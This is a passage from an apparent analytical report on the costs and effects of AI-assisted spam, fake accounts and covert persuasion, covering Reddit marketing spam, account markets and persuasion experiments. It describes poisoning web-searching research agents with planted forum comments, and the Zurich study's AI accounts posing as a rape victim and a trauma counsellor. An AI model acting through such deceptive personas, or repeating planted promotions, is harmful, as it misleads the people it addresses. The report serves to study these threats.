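| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% |

The average removal rate was 50.4 percent, up from 13 percent in 2024. On X, though, replacement accounts cost so little that even if each one lasts for only two posts, it adds less than a cent to the cost of each post. VKontakte, a Russian social network, has high prices and frequent removals, but the fake engagement from its deleted accounts stayed online. These accounts belonged to vendors who sell engagement in bulk, so a carefully run persona might last much longer.

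If writing accounts for a share *s* of an operation's budget and its cost falls by a fraction *r*, the operation's total cost falls by *s × r*. Musser found that a highly reliable model could reduce the cost of content by up to 70 percent. With the full 70 percent reduction, an operation that spends 20 percent of its budget on writing would save 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percent, of its total cost. Even free text would save it only 20 percent. Writing's share of the budget is close to zero for an email spammer like Storm and much higher for a troll factory with hundreds of paid commenters.

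Writing can also be a small part of the cost of ambitious political operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that a user linked to Rybar, the pro-Kremlin media group, asked ChatGPT for help with plans for covert campaigns in Africa. Some plans involved local agents and large events, and the most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. If that project included 100,000 posts written by people at 36 cents each, writing would cost $36,000, or 6 percent of the maximum budget, and a 70 percent saving on it would reduce the total by about 4 percent. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the plans.

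### Paying for an audience

A newly verified account has no followers, so some operators buy an established one. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala et al., 2024) found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024, at a median price of $157. The median was $17 on X, $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok. An account bought for $157 and used for 1,000 posts adds about 16 cents to the cost of each post, many times the cost of generating the text with a model.

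Buyers may get less than they expect. The median TikTok account had 20,807 followers among listings that gave a follower count, but only one follower among the accounts that the researchers could look up. These are different sets of accounts, so the gap doesn't prove that sellers lied. The followers may also care little about politics, since the largest category for sale was humour and memes. OpenAI exposed an operation that ran a Facebook page called "Kenya Watchtower", which had started out as "Farmtown5". The name change suggests that the operators had bought the page from an unrelated supplier.

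Advertising is another way to reach people. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues spent €130 on advertisements through fake accounts they had bought, and got 206,234 views but only 200 likes. That works out to about 0.06 euro cents per view and 65 cents per like.

The Rybar case, which OpenAI named "Fish Food", comes close to a natural experiment on how much the audience matters. The operator used one prompt to generate seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, was seen more than 150,000 times, and the least-viewed, from an account with 827 followers, was seen 57 times. OpenAI concludes that follower counts were more likely than the use of AI to have determined the views.

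The comparison is useful because the model, the prompt and the operator stayed the same while the audience changed. It shows that AI-written text doesn't attract an audience by itself. However, the six tweets had different wording, and the operator didn't assign them to accounts at random. Reposts, timing or X's ranking system could also have affected the results. The larger account got about 25 views for every 100 followers and the smaller one about 7, so follower counts don't fully explain the difference in views. The case includes no human-written tweets for comparison, so it can't show whether a model's text attracts more or fewer readers than a person's. View counts also don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. OpenAI has a commercial interest in finding that its product wasn't the decisive factor, though the numbers for these two accounts do support its conclusion.

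An operator can also reach other people's audiences by replying to their posts. Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts, writes in a section of the NATO centre's 2026 report that older bots mostly promoted one another's posts. Newer ones, it says, look for popular posts by journalists, influencers and public figures, and leave AI-written comments that fit the discussion. Cheap text partly replaces an audience in this case, because a model can write a relevant reply to each of thousands of posts. Cyabra argues that even a few such comments can shape readers' opinions, but its evidence covers where the accounts post and how they behave, not their effect on readers.

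### Making accounts more expensive

Dek and Roozenbeek's team suggests regulating SIM cards, since every phone-verified account needs a number. In April 2025 the UK became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms. Russia banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, though vendors based in Russia still sold numbers from other countries. A national law is therefore most useful against fake local accounts on WhatsApp and Telegram, and much less useful on Facebook, where operators can use a number from a cheaper country.

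Raising prices can also burden honest users more than attackers. In one of Maleki and colleagues' examples, an honest user buys a single code while an attacker buys SIM cards and uses each for five accounts. Making codes a cent more expensive costs the honest user a cent and doesn't affect the attacker. Limiting each number to three accounts raises the attacker's bill for 60 accounts from $5.38 to $8.74, while a person with one account pays no more than before. But the attacker can still afford many accounts at about 15 cents each, and the limit inconveniences people who have good reasons to keep several accounts on one number.

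Ordinary people also use the verification market. An investigation by *The i Paper*, republished as *The new threat from Russia and China is in your mobile phone* (2026), found that thousands of Britons use temporary numbers from Russian and Chinese companies to stay anonymous while shopping or dating online. Officials warn that data from the Russian sites could help the Russian government. Closing such services would protect customers from that risk but leave them with one fewer way to keep their own numbers private.

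Identity checks raise the price much further. *SoK* (2023), a paper on verifying people online, estimates that a fake ID costs $200. If every account needed a separate ID, that would add 20 cents to the cost of each post for an account that lasted 1,000 posts. But honest users would have to hand over their documents too, and some, such as government critics, might stop posting if a platform, or a state with access to its records, could link their accounts to their names.

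Proof-of-personhood systems try to limit the number of accounts per person without revealing who each person is. In *Clear Human Web*, Porcelli (2026) proposes that people show identity data from a digital wallet once to an issuer, which gives them a limited number of anonymous tokens. The browser uses one token at each participating site, revealing only that the token is valid and comes from an issuer the site trusts. World ID instead scans people's irises with a device called the Orb to check that they haven't enrolled before. *BioBind* (2026) explains that users still have to trust whatever handles their biometric data. For example, one of World ID's draft designs for later checks uses a sealed cloud system that has access to the raw data.

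Neither approach would stop people from renting out their identities. If each person could have only one account per site, an operator who wanted a hundred accounts would need a hundred willing people. That would be a serious obstacle for a lone spammer, but less of one for an organisation like the Internet Research Agency, which already had more than 400 employees.

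## Forum spam, affiliate links and hidden advertising

Forum spammers have to cover their costs from what their posts bring in, so the cost of a comment can determine whether they post it. A troll factory, by contrast, can lose money on every comment as long as its sponsor keeps paying.

### How a forum spammer works

Spammers first look for discussions whose readers might buy something. Keyword searches have long handled most of this. Spammers can also use a language model to identify whether someone wants a recommendation or is only complaining about a product, so they can avoid replying to the wrong posts.

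The spammer also needs an account with a believable history. Mashable describes promotional Reddit accounts with past posts and natural-looking exchanges with other users, which mention a brand at well-chosen moments in busy threads. A model can write the harmless posts for such a history, but it can't make the account older.

Models change the reply-writing step most, because a good reply has to fit the question. Early in 2026, someone on a Reddit skincare forum asked about a brand of acne spray. Another user answered that they hadn't tried it but liked a rival brand's spray, and mentioned its concentration and its acceptance by an eczema association. The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?* reports that the same account had praised the rival spray in several other threads, including some about unrelated products. Neither the brand nor the account's owner answered the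 reporter's questions, so it's unclear whether a person or a program wrote the comments, or whether anyone paid for them.

Spammers also have to place a link or brand name. The volunteers who moderate Reddit's topic forums (subreddits) used to look for tracked links, gushing reviews and photographs copied from product listings. They now also see one account ask how everyone keeps track of their skincare routine, and many others reply with the names of AI skincare apps. Some planted replies raise a small doubt, such as a worry that the product would be too harsh, before praising it. A language model can produce any of these formats on request.

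When a platform bans a spammer's account, the spammer has to buy or register another, and better writing doesn't help with that. Reddit allows labeled automated accounts that follow its other rules, but forbids using scripts or AI to create accounts.

Companies sell several of these steps as a package. In 2024, ReplyGuy advertised itself as "the AI that plugs your product on Reddit", according to 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google*. Its sample posts promoted a text-to-voice product and a debt consolidation programme. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) describes a newer service, RedRover, which offers "an army of agents" to publish blog articles and Reddit posts. These sales pitches don't show how many of the posts stay online or whether customers make their money back.

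### Commissions, search rankings and chatbots

The simplest way for a spammer to make money is to earn commission on an affiliate link. This requires readers to click the link before a moderator removes the post.

A link can also help a spammer even if nobody clicks it. Search engines treat links from established sites as a sign of quality, so a link on a well-known forum can raise the spammer's site in the results. Forum threads can also rank highly themselves. Tech Brew reports that Google has adjusted its rankings to favour forums such as Reddit, and many people add "reddit" to their searches to avoid pages written for search engines. A recommendation planted in a popular thread can therefore reach shoppers for years if nobody removes it.

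The newest way to make money from the recommendation is to get a chatbot to repeat it. Chatbots that search the web often draw on forum discussions, and marketers call the effort to influence their answers generative engine optimisation. Semrush, which sells search marketing tools, found Reddit cited in 11.3 percent of responses from ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode, according to EMARKETER's *Reddit's GEO crackdown could raise the stakes for AI visibility strategies*. Citation rates can change within months. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) reported that Profound, another marketing company, found that ChatGPT's citations of Reddit fell from 1.8 percent in June 2025 to 1.2 percent that autumn. The two companies may not be measuring the same thing, and both do business with marketers who want to appear in chatbots' answers.

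Some search marketing specialists told The Verge that a brand no longer needs a link for a chatbot to cite it, only a mention. Without a tracked link, moderators lose one of their best clues, because a post that only names a brand looks much like an ordinary recommendation.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested how easily a planted comment could influence AI tools that search the web and write reports. The tools often retrieved the same few forum pages for different questions on a topic. In a simulation, adding a short promotional text to one of those pages was often enough to get an invented product or business into the reports. The researchers altered the search results the tools received, not the live web, so the experiment didn't test whether moderators would have removed the comment first. Excluding all user-written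 content stopped the manipulation but made the reports worse.

*Position: Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) raises the concern that this market rewards concealment. US consumer protection rules require companies to label paid advertisements. A company that hides its promotion in an apparently neutral discussion avoids both the label and the cost of an ad, and can gain an advantage over competitors who advertise openly.

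It's much less certain that a mention by a chatbot leads to sales. Zhang and colleagues found only anecdotes and marketers' own case studies to support claims of higher profits. Maya Adivi, a moderator of r/SkincareAddiction who has also worked in marketing, told The Verge that nobody knows exactly how to get into chatbots' answers, but everyone says Reddit is important. As long as clients believe this, an agency can earn its fee even if the work doesn't lead to any sales.

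Companies also post fake product reviews to get chatbots to recommend their products, according to TechCentral.ie's *Reddit deploys AI in fight against manipulation by bots* (2026). Reviews are easy to generate because they are short and readers rarely expect the reviewer to answer questions. But if a shop accepts reviews only from buyers, the spammer has to pay for a purchase as well as the text.

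### When a post pays for itself

For a spammer who lives on commissions, the revenue from a post depends on three quantities: the share of posts that survive long enough for people to read them (*s*), the number of sales per surviving post (*c*), and the commission on each sale (*m*). The costs are the text (*t*) and, as before, the account's price spread over the posts it makes (*a/k*). The post makes a profit when:

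s × c × m > t + a/k

Suppose, for illustration, that half of a spammer's posts survive, one surviving post in a thousand leads to a sale, and each sale pays $10. The average post then earns 0.5 × 0.001 × $10, or half a cent. The table below combines these figures with a price of ten cents per account and costs from earlier sections.

| How the spammer gets the text | Cost of text | Posts per account | Total cost per post | Profit or loss per post |
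|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 44 cents | 100 | 44.1 cents | −43.6 cents |
| Generated, then reviewed by a worker | 8.1 cents | 100 | 8.2 cents | −7.7 cents |
| Generated without review | 0.1 cents | 10 | 1.1 cents | −0.6 cents |
| Generated without review | 0.1 cents | 25 | 0.5 cents | 0 |
| Generated without review | 0.1 cents | 100 | 0.2 cents | +0.3 cents |

Handwritten posts and generated posts that a worker has to check both cost more than they earn here, even if the account is free. An unreviewed generated post earns 0.4 cents more than its text costs, so a ten-cent account has to last for at least 25 posts to pay for itself. If each account lasts for 100 posts, a million posts use up 10,000 accounts and make a profit of $3,000.

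Cheaper text would make little further difference, because even if it were free, the account would have to last for 20 posts. Moderation matters more. If only a quarter of posts survive instead of half, revenue falls to a quarter of a cent and the account has to last for 67 posts.

The low earnings per comment also limit how elaborate the automation can be. The agents that use the most tokens would cost nearly a cent per comment even with a cheap model, about twice what the comment earns. A spammer earning this little would do better to find threads with ordinary search software and use the model only to write the comments.

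Small savings per post can expand spam more than they expand state propaganda. At 44 cents a comment, a spammer who earns $10 per sale needs about one sale for every 23 posts to break even, which rules out most discussions. At half a cent, one sale for every 2,000 posts is enough, so many more threads become worth spamming. A government doesn't face this threshold because it pays for posts that earn nothing. When posts become cheaper, it may post more, spend the savings elsewhere or keep the same staff. The growth of spam is still limited, because spammers compete for the same buyers and readers learn to distrust recommendations.

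Chatbots make some posts worth more, because a post that reaches a chatbot's users can be valuable even if few people read the original thread. It may not have to stay up for long either. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM promotes brands through such posts, said ChatGPT had cited some of its posts within a day and that Reddit had since removed some of them. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) quotes her advice to keep posting new material so that there is always something left to cite. An agency that receives a dollar for each post can make a profit even if it pays people 44 cents to write each one, though using a model would increase that profit.

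### Hidden advertising on Reddit

Some hidden advertising doesn't depend on cheap text. Within a week, moderators of r/indieheads, a music forum, found four accounts that they believed belonged to record labels. The accounts talked only about their own labels' artists, and a moderator thought one comment sounded like a social media manager had written it. The moderators then let labels take part openly under verified accounts, and dozens signed up.

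Other forums have become stricter. The moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and self-experimentation, said companies were posting there to influence chatbots. Koebler reports that the moderators limited discussion of peptides and hormone replacement therapy to weekly threads after Reddit's tools failed to solve the problem. One moderator worried that a reader might buy an unsafe product and get hurt. The restriction also affects everyone who wants to discuss these treatments honestly.

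Moderators of r/loseit, a weight-loss forum, keep a list of brands they suspect of hidden advertising and automatically filter posts that mention those brands. Dan, one of the moderators, told The Verge that ordinary people may not name the smartwatch they bought, while advertisers use exact brand names and pack in keywords. A language model can vary the wording of an advertisement, but the brand's name usually has to stay in it, so a filter can still catch it.

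Reading a post is not always enough to tell whether it is an advertisement. The labelling guidelines for *CHASM* (2026), a study of hidden advertising on Chinese social media, require people to examine the pictures and comments as well as the text, and to avoid mistaking ordinary posts about daily life for advertisements. Suspicion also has drawbacks. Adivi says that even a long, careful discussion of a scientific study can now look dubious, and that she has become warier of small brands, although she wants more of them to succeed.

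Reddit reports that its users wrote 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, and that volunteer moderators removed more than 81 million. Automated tools handled 68.6 percent of those removals, which left about 25 million for people, or nearly 140,000 a day. Many of the removals had nothing to do with spam, since moderators also remove posts that are off topic or badly formatted. Spam made up 54 percent of the posts, comments and messages that Reddit's own staff removed.

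The Star reports that moderators made just over 52 percent of all removals, which appears to understate their role. The percentage matches 81 million out of 154 million, a total that includes posts users deleted themselves.

Reddit has also improved its own systems for catching spam, which use language models to look for coordinated behaviour. In July 2026 it announced that they had caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter, equal to about 0.2 percent of the number users wrote each day in late 2025. The company also cancelled nearly two million false votes a day, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. Users saw 20 percent less spam, though Engadget compares this with the previous three months and The Star with a year earlier.

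Reddit says it is catching more spam because its tools have improved, and it doesn't think spam has increased much overall. If that is right, cheap text hasn't yet increased spam as much as expected from the profit calculation. But Reddit can only count the spam it finds, and it has a reason to sound reassuring because it sells advertising and licenses its users' posts to AI companies.

Other measures make accounts harder to keep. Reddit now labels permitted automated accounts and asks suspicious ones to show that a human runs them, without requiring a real name, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* reports that Reddit also removes an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day. At ten cents each, replacing them would cost their owners $10,000 a day. Some marketers found their own subreddits to avoid hostile moderators.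 Ahmed says this has helped customers in niche industries get cited by chatbots, though she acknowledges that the risk of suspension has grown.

Most of these measures target deception rather than AI. Reddit bans spam across the site but has no general rule against machine-written posts, and lets individual subreddits decide whether to allow them. Similarly, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* that just over two thirds of the 40 large platforms they examined had explicit rules on AI-generated material, and that most of these focused on applying existing content rules to it and on disclosure.

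### Digg's two months in 2026

Digg, a site where users share and vote on links, was a popular rival to Reddit in the 2000s. Its founder, Kevin Rose, and Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian bought it in 2025. They planned to combine several ways of checking that users were genuine, and considered requiring people to prove they owned a product before joining certain communities, according to 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*. The open beta began on 14 January 2026, according to TechSpot (2026), and the site had closed by 13 March.

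In Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), chief executive Justin Mezzell blamed "an unprecedented bot problem". Spammers had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, and automated accounts arrived within hours. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside suppliers, but still couldn't trust the site's votes and comments.

The speed of the attack makes sense given how spammers earn money. A new forum has few readers, so commissions there would be tiny, but Digg's old reputation with Google made links there valuable before the site had rebuilt an audience.

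The letter doesn't show that language models caused the failure. Mezzell mentions "sophisticated AI agents" alongside automated accounts, but doesn't say how many of the banned accounts used a language model. Ordinary software can register accounts, post links and cast votes. Mezzell also admits that Digg underestimated how hard it would be to draw people away from their existing communities. We can't tell from the letter whether Digg would have survived without the bots, and a struggling company may find it easier to blame bots than a lack of interest.

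Digg relaunched in May as an AI news aggregator. According to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*, it follows 1,000 people in the field on X, so it no longer relies on strangers to choose what appears.

Commenters on Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026) suggested charging for accounts, and one pointed to Something Awful, a forum that has long charged $10 to join. In the example above, a $10 account would have to last for 2,500 posts to pay for itself, compared with 25 for a ten-cent account. The fee would be less of a deterrent to a propaganda organisation, which could open 400 accounts for $4,000. It would also turn away some honest newcomers, a serious drawback for a forum struggling to attract members.

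### What happened when Stack Exchange forums banned generated answers

Forums can also ban machine-written text whether or not it advertises anything. Stack Exchange, a network of nearly 180 question-and-answer communities, is a good place to test the effect of such bans because only some of its communities introduced them. In *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) studied the period from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to 8 April 2023, during which 18 communities banned generated answers.

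The researchers matched 15 of these with 85 communities that had no ban but were similar in age, subject, activity and other characteristics, then compared how the two groups changed from week to week. This method, called difference-in-differences, controls for permanent differences between communities and for changes that affect all of them at once. It assumes that the two groups would have changed in similar ways without the bans.

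The bans seem to have reduced machine-written answers without eliminating them. A detector flagged 3.6 percent of the roughly 230,000 answers in the sample. Before the bans, the rates were similar in communities that later introduced them and in those that didn't. The rate then fell sharply in communities with bans and rose slightly in the others. Detectors make mistakes, so the difference between the two groups is more informative than the exact percentage.

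After a ban, the number of questions rose by an average of 13 percent, and the number of answers per question didn't change significantly. The share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours fell from about 16 percent by 3.3 percentage points, a drop of about a fifth.

The significant effects all came from communities outside science and technology, such as those about culture and the arts. The number of questions in these communities rose by about 22 percent, while the share that quickly received an accepted answer fell by 6.7 percentage points, or roughly a third. Ma and colleagues suggest that people in these communities value answers from other people more, and that those who write the answers had been saving time with ChatGPT. Both questions and answers became longer and more sociable after the bans.

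So few answers looked machine-written that questions may have increased more because people were promised human answers than because bad answers were removed. The result also varies with the setting. An earlier study by Wang and Zheng, which Ma and colleagues cite, found that both questions and answers declined after a ban in communities dominated by the programming site Stack Overflow.

Some of the bans came within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so there was little earlier data for comparison, although the results held up when the researchers left out the earliest bans. The models of early 2023 were also much weaker than today's, so a ban now might remove more good answers and be harder to enforce. Many of the people affected by the bans were probably trying to help or earn reputation points rather than sell something. A ban may stop honest contributors from using a tool that helped them answer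 faster, but spammers who already break a forum's advertising rules have little reason to obey a rule about AI.

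## Fake personas in conversation, and whether they persuade

A spammer who recommends a product on a forum can often leave after one comment. An operator who wants to change a stranger's mind, or to pass as a regular member of a community, has to maintain a persona through replies, disagreements and weeks of ordinary chat. Older operations needed people to write these conversations, which took them more time per post than anything else they wrote.

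### What a persona needs that a single post doesn't

A persona has to be consistent, because anyone can check the account's earlier posts. If the persona is a woman who mentioned her two daughters in March, she can't say in May that she has no children. The operator also has to give her a past by posting about work, pets or football, and has to respond to what other people wrote. Those people may reply within a minute or in the middle of the night, and someone has to be available when they do.

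The Internet Research Agency's staff wrote far fewer posts an hour for their Twitter personas than Cyber Front Z's staff wrote as comments under videos, so each post cost more in labour. At Musser's midpoint wage of $5.47 an hour, a persona's tweet cost 88 cents to $1.09 and a comment cost 22 to 27 cents.

A language model remembers nothing between requests, so the operator's software has to store the persona's biography and past conversations and send them again each time. If the biography takes up *f* tokens and each exchange adds *m* more, then over *n* replies the model reads roughly:

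n × f + m × n(n − 1) / 2

With a biography of 500 tokens and 450 tokens per exchange, the model reads about 9,750 tokens and writes about 2,400 in a conversation with six replies. That costs at most 1.6 cents at DeepSeek's peak price, counting every token at the higher output rate. A persona with 20,000 tokens of history, or about 15,000 words, would cost up to 2.6 cents per reply. A person would need about an hour to reread that much. The operator can reduce the cost by having the model summarise older conversations.

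### Early bots on Reddit and 4chan

In October 2020 Philip Winston, a software developer, became suspicious of a Reddit account called thegentlemetre because it was posting long answers on r/AskReddit about once a minute. He traced the writing to an app built on GPT-3, and the posts stopped when the app's developer blocked the account. The account had been active for about a week, and some users had replied sincerely to its comments about suicide.

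In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, trained an open-weight model on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, which is known for racism and abuse. He called it GPT-4chan and had bots use it to post more than 30,000 messages on the board. Users there are anonymous and threads soon disappear, so the bots did not need a posting history or a memory. Kilcher did not measure whether they changed anyone's mind.

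### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment makes them reconsider, they award its writer a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments there, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*.

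The team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the process. Software removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions:

- Generic: the models saw only the post.
- Personalised: another model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
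- Community-aligned: the replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

For each post, the system generated 16 drafts, and a model compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher read every comment to check for harmful content. The accounts waited before posting, usually about 15 minutes. Sixteen drafts of 300 tokens each would cost about 0.6 cents in output tokens at DeepSeek's peak price, so the researcher's time was probably the larger expense.

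| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

These rates cover 478 of the 1,061 posts the team commented on, because the team excluded deleted posts. The Decoder reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, a rate of 7.7 percent. That rate counts every comment, and the accounts must have commented more than once on some posts.

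The experiment had no randomised human group. The human figure comes from ordinary users, who chose which posts to answer and didn't write 16 drafts of each reply, and many of whom may have put in little effort. The team partly addressed this by comparing its results with those of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised condition did better than 99 percent of them, and better than 98 percent of those who had also earned many deltas before. A fair test of models against people would still have required randomly assigning some posts to human writers with the same time and instructions.

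Excluding deleted posts removed 55 percent of the sample, which could bias the rates if people were more likely to delete a post after some kinds of reply than others. A delta is also weak evidence of lasting persuasion. The person awarding it came to the forum asking for counterarguments, may have changed only part of their view, and wasn't asked again later. The experiment didn't measure the effect on other readers, who greatly outnumber the people who start discussions.

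The comparisons between the three AI conditions are more reliable because the team assigned them at random. Guessing who the poster was made almost no difference. Imitating the forum's successful comments seems to have roughly halved the success rate.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in late April 2025 and called it unauthorised. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reproduces part of their announcement. The researchers defended the setting as ethical because people on the forum ask for arguments against their views, and said disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. But users who had agreed to argue with other people hadn't agreed to take part in research or to have a model infer their ethnicity and politics. According to the moderators, the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma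 counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The team wrote in its summary that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. A university spokeswoman confirmed to the Washington Post that a faculty committee had reviewed the project (Ho, 2025). Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, announced legal demands and said he wanted the researchers "held accountable for their misdeeds". The team later decided not to publish the full study.

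The secrecy that caused the dispute also made the evidence unusual, because the people in the experiment weren't paid, didn't know anyone was studying them, and could ignore the comments.

### From propaganda articles to conversations

Most other evidence comes from surveys. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared six articles from covert campaigns, probably aligned with Iran or Russia, with three articles that GPT-3 wrote on each of the same topics. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults were shown some of these articles. Agreement with the propagandists' main claim was 24.4 percent among people who had read nothing on the topic, 47.4 percent among those who read the original propaganda, and 43.5 percent among those who read GPT-3's version.

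A little human help made GPT-3's articles about as persuasive as the original propaganda. Discarding the two articles that failed to make the intended claim raised agreement to 45.6 percent, and giving GPT-3 better-written instructions and examples raised it to 46.4 percent. Neither result differed significantly from that of the original propaganda. With the better instructions and the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7 percent. That figure is probably too high for a real propagandist, who would have to guess which articles would work, whereas the researchers chose the best ones using the survey results.

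Later work confirmed that messages written by a model can change attitudes. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in three experiments with 4,829 people, including on divisive subjects such as an assault weapons ban.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether conversation adds to a model's persuasiveness. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference in average agreement between them and a control group, so an effect of 10 points doesn't mean that 10 percent of people switched sides.

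Talking to GPT-4o changed people's views by 2.9 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written, an increase of 41 percent. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52 percent. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers also tested what makes a model more persuasive:

- Personal information about the participant added 0.4 points on average, and never more than 1 point. This agrees with the small difference in Zurich.
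- Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.
- Using a second model to choose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies added 2.3 points for open-weight models. It made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The last result means an operator doesn't need an expensive model to get a persuasive one. But generating the drafts multiplies the inference cost, and the researchers trained the second model on more than 56,000 conversations, which an operator would have to collect or get from someone else.

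More persuasive settings also tended to make models less accurate. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. But false claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling one model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive.

The evidence on conversation is mixed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues' positive result for conversation carries more weight because their sample was much larger. Tailoring added little across the studies, which weakens the 2023 forecast that cheap tailoring would be a major advantage for propagandists.

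### Conversations with voters

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on voters during election campaigns. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. Polskie Radio reports that these effects were about four times as large as those of video advertisements in earlier American elections. Roughly a third of the effect remained a month later.

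The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where the researchers tested about 1,500 and 2,100 people, according to Scientific American. Opposition voters there moved by up to 10 points. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, said about one in ten participants in the two countries changed their answer when asked how they would vote that day (The Star's *Studies* (2025)). The largest shifts were among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, a subject on which many voters may not have had firm views.

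These were answers to a survey soon after a conversation, and the researchers didn't observe how anyone voted. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The experiment therefore tested a chatbot that campaigned openly, and a hidden persona might do better or worse.

### Models against champion debaters

By 2026 models were more persuasive than experts in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with five groups of people. The groups included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The researchers offered experts prizes of up to £1,000 and didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model.

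| Persuader | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the same comparison, debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the models replied with 294 words in under a second. At Musser's midpoint wage of $5.47 an hour, six replies at the debaters' speed would cost 87 cents, and paying someone for a full 14-minute conversation, the typical length, would cost $1.28. Inference for a chatbot conversation cost around 5 cents in an earlier study, so using a model cuts the cost by about 95 percent. A person earning $5.47 an hour is also unlikely to argue as well as a champion debater.

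The models lost their advantage when the researchers limited them to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. They made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and were almost exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. Across all the conditions in these comparisons, the size of the persuasive effect correlated closely with the number of claims, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so an operator loses little by skipping fact-checking.

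This limits what a disguised persona can do. An account posing as an ordinary person in a chat would look suspicious if it answered every message instantly with 300 words. But on a forum such as r/changemyview, long comments are normal and nobody expects an instant reply. The experiment limited length and speed together, so we can't tell whether a persona that writes long replies slowly would keep most of the advantage. Even at human speed, a model can hold thousands of conversations at once, compared with a few for a human debater.

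The effects had shrunk when the researchers contacted participants again, after a median of 10 months. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations also faded. Participants who talked to a model gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. An operator who wants lasting change would probably have to talk to people repeatedly, but the researchers didn't test whether that works.

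### What it costs to persuade one person

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* gives the most detailed estimate of cost per person persuaded. It starts with an experiment on tuition fees for undocumented immigrants with 5,198 people. A conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised the share of people who supported the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. Whether the chatbot claimed to be a person or said it was an AI made no detectable difference.

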